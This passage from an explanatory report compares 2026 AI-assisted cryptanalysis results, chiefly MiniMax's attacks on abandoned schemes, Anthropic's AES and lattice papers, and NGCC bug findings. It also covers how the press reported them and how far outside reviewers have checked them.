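The designers of most of MiniMax's targets also have little reason to respond. By contrast, HAWK was still a live candidate when Anthropic attacked it in July, and its designers withdrew it within a day. A day later, Cong Ling, whose group had also been attacking HAWK, wrote on NIST's post-quantum forum that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis", as Saarinen records. Among MiniMax's targets, Waterfall's designer conceded defeat in 2008 and gains nothing by conceding again. The designers of COLM and SBC-VOLE still stand behind security claims that MiniMax's attacks contradict, so months of silence from them would be more surprising.

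The checks may be missing more from lack of interest than from difficulty. TII supplies scripts for checking solutions to its McEliece challenge. Saarinen ran them on the keys he recovered with AI help in August, and posted the keys online. If MiniMax's repository contains its 94 keys, anyone could run the scripts on them in an afternoon.

The lack of a refutation is weak evidence in MiniMax's favour. The code is public, and a sceptic who found that the Waterfall program produced no collisions could easily publicise that, but we don't know whether any sceptic has run the program.

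### How the press told it

The longer Chinese articles presented the release as a national achievement in "AI for science", the use of AI to make scientific discoveries. 高's headline describes a "domestic model" entering the deep waters of the field and solving an 18-year-old cold case in milliseconds. According to the article, Anthropic made the first breakthrough in July, and a Chinese team then went further across a wider range of schemes.

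凤凰网 lists MiniMax's attacks with other recent AI results, including the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow, and two results on black holes, before turning to drug discovery and cancer. The list shows readers how fast AI is advancing, but it makes very different results look similar. The world's best mathematicians had been unable to settle the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, while Waterfall-256 held up for about two months under its first serious analysis.

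TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, published three paragraphs. It said the model "helped discover" attacks on "experimental cryptographic schemes", and much of the last paragraph describes what the work does not establish.

In Germany, *MiniMax-KI soll Verschlüsselungen aus der Forschung geknackt haben* (Seyfferth, 2026) was cautious, starting with its title, which means roughly "MiniMax AI is said to have cracked encryption schemes from research". The word *soll* marks the claim as hearsay.

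The contrast between Chinese and foreign coverage isn't complete. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, carried MiniMax's statement about AES, RSA and SHA-256 on the evening of the announcement. Seventeen minutes later, the business news site 钛媒体 repeated the company's claims in a short item without the statement. 凤凰网's much longer article also omits it. Faisal includes the statement and reports that the results haven't been reproduced, but the headline refers to puzzles that "no one had solved", which is untrue of the McEliece instances that already had public solutions.

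钛媒体 reported that an AI had broken several candidates for US standards. The word "candidates" is accurate, but few readers outside cryptography would guess that these had lost their contests between 2009 and 2020.

### Seven rounds of AES

Researchers had used neural networks against ciphers before 2026, but Saarinen points out that they trained a network on samples of a cipher's inputs and outputs, as in Gohr's 2019 attack on the cipher SPECK. In what people now call AI cryptanalysis, a language model studies the cipher's design and looks for a mathematical weakness, as a human specialist would.

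Anthropic published two results of this kind in July. One was the attack on HAWK, and the other was an improved attack by Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* explains how the AES attack works.

The new attack builds on one from 2013, in which the attacker computes forward from the message and backward from the ciphertext and looks for a match in the middle. A huge precomputed table describes the four middle rounds. To use it, the attacker has to guess several key bytes. For one of them, the 2013 attack requires trying all 256 values and rebuilding the lookup data each time.

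Anthropic's model found a way to avoid those 256 attempts, and Nasr and Carlini call this method the Möbius Bridge. One step of AES replaces each byte with its reciprocal in a finite field of 256 elements. As a result, a value d in the table and the matching value g on the attacker's side satisfy g = s²/d ⊕ s, where s is an unknown byte that is the same for the whole collection. If the attacker replaces each d in the table with v = 1/d, the formula becomes g = s²v ⊕ s. The attacker's collection is then the table's collection with every value multiplied by s² and XORed with s.

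Some properties of a collection stay the same under any change of this sort. With ordinary numbers, multiplying 1, 2 and 4 by 3 and adding 5 gives 8, 11 and 17, and the second gap is still twice the first. The attack computes a fingerprint that also stays the same, so the attacker can look for a match without knowing s.

Computing the fingerprint takes a lot of work, which offsets part of the 256-fold saving. Nasr and Carlini estimate that, after further optimisations, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the old one, taking between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps instead of 2^99. It still needs about 2^105 chosen message blocks, all encrypted under the same key. Transmitting them at a terabyte a second would take about 20 trillion years.

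Since nobody can run the full attack, Nasr and Carlini tested it in pieces. They ran the whole method on a toy version of AES with a 24-bit key. On the real seven-round cipher, they recovered all 50 planted keys, but only by skipping the two steps that are too big to carry out. They gave the program the one table entry that should match and the rare pair of messages that a real attacker would have to find. They also proved the central formula in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Cryptographers outside Anthropic commented on an early draft, but broader review had only begun.

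The model produced the main idea after three days. Nasr and Carlini then spent several hundred hours over nearly a month checking the claims and writing the paper. Most of MiniMax's attacks need far less checking because a program can demonstrate them. Only its theoretical attacks on 9 to 12 rounds of ARADI would need the same careful checking as the AES attack.

### China's NGCC competition

In September, researchers used AI tools on NGCC, the Chinese contest mentioned earlier, which had just opened. Ivezic counted 104 public findings, but some are bugs in code rather than broken schemes. In the summary, Ivezic credits AI only with the sweep that found such bugs, so the five broken designs may be human work.

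Finding bugs is most useful this early, when the NGCC designers can still correct their code and the evaluators can drop a broken design before spending time on it. By contrast, MIM found the typo in DRS nearly eight years after NIST had dropped the scheme. The sweep for coding mistakes is less impressive as cryptanalysis than a collision in Blender-256, but it probably did more for the security of cryptography that people may one day use.

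### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November, ten days after MiniMax's release, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. They caused much more alarm because they concern ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US post-quantum standards for key encapsulation and signatures. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes a weekend of speculation beforehand that an AI company had broken widely used encryption.

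The main paper presents a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, the highly symmetrical lattices that both standards rely on. The algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time, like the McEliece distinguisher described earlier. Cryptographers had expected such problems to take exponential time even on a quantum computer.

An algorithm can be much faster in this sense and still be useless at realistic sizes. Suppose one attack takes 2^n steps and another takes n^(20 log n), with the logarithm in base 2. For n = 4,096, the second attack is far faster, taking 2^2880 steps instead of 2^4096. But for n = 256, it takes 2^1280 steps, while the first takes only 2^256. These formulas are invented, but the real situation is similar. CIRG estimates that using the new attack on even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with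 302 digits. The best previously known attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from feasible.

The attack is also limited because its advantage increases with n, the size of each structured component, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more components.

CIRG nevertheless expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't predict whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. According to Otto, Anthropic says it is somewhat less confident in the underlying mathematics over the long run, though it still counts the two standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

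In the rest of the release, Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on schemes that use unstructured lattices, which are slower but give an attacker less symmetry to exploit. The other three papers strengthen the theory behind those slower schemes. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security.

On 3 December, NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that companies including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI joined the NSA in urging a fast move to post-quantum cryptography. The new attack weakens post-quantum standards in theory, but CIRG points out that breaking the older systems they replace would take a far smaller quantum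 computer than the attack requires.

### How MiniMax's release compares

| Work | Target | Result | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AES (July) | Seven of the ten rounds of a standard in use | Theoretical attack, 200 to 800 times faster | Comments on a draft; wider review only begun |
| Anthropic, HAWK (July) | Candidate in a current contest | Attack that halves the scheme's strength in bits | Designers withdrew the scheme the next day |
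| NGCC findings (September) | Entries in a current contest | Code bugs found with AI help; five designs broken by other researchers | Public findings; AI's part in the five breaks unclear |
| MiniMax (20 November) | Former candidates, research designs and challenges | Mostly practical attacks, plus code bugs and faster solvers | No published check known by early December |
| Anthropic, lattices (30 November) | Mathematics behind standards in use | Theoretical quantum attack; three papers that support other schemes | CIRG assessment the same day; NIST statement three days later |

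MiniMax's release has by far the widest range of targets from a single model. It describes attacks on nine designs or problems, as well as bugs in ten other schemes, while each of Anthropic's results concerns one scheme or family of schemes. Most of MiniMax's attacks also finish in seconds or minutes on ordinary hardware. Nobody can run Anthropic's AES attack or its quantum algorithm at full size, so readers who can't follow the mathematics have to rely on experts to judge those results.

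The tradeoff is that MiniMax's targets matter less. The AES result bears on the safety margin of a cipher that protects much of the world's data, and the lattice papers concern standards that companies are adopting now. No comparable group of users depends on any scheme MiniMax broke, partly because a scheme that a program can break in seconds is unlikely to survive the scrutiny that comes before wide use.

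Outside review has depended more on the importance of the target than on how hard the result is to check. Although Anthropic's quantum algorithm is very hard to assess, it had a panel's verdict on the day it was published. A competent programmer could test the Waterfall-256 attack in about an hour, but there is no record of anyone doing so.

Anthropic also told its reviewers where it had found no improvement. CIRG urges AI companies to routinely report their failed attacks as well as their successful ones, along with the work that went into each. MiniMax reported only its successes, as Faisal noted in November. For people who rely on AES, a statement that MIM had spent a month on seven-round AES without making progress would be more useful than a collision in another abandoned hash function.
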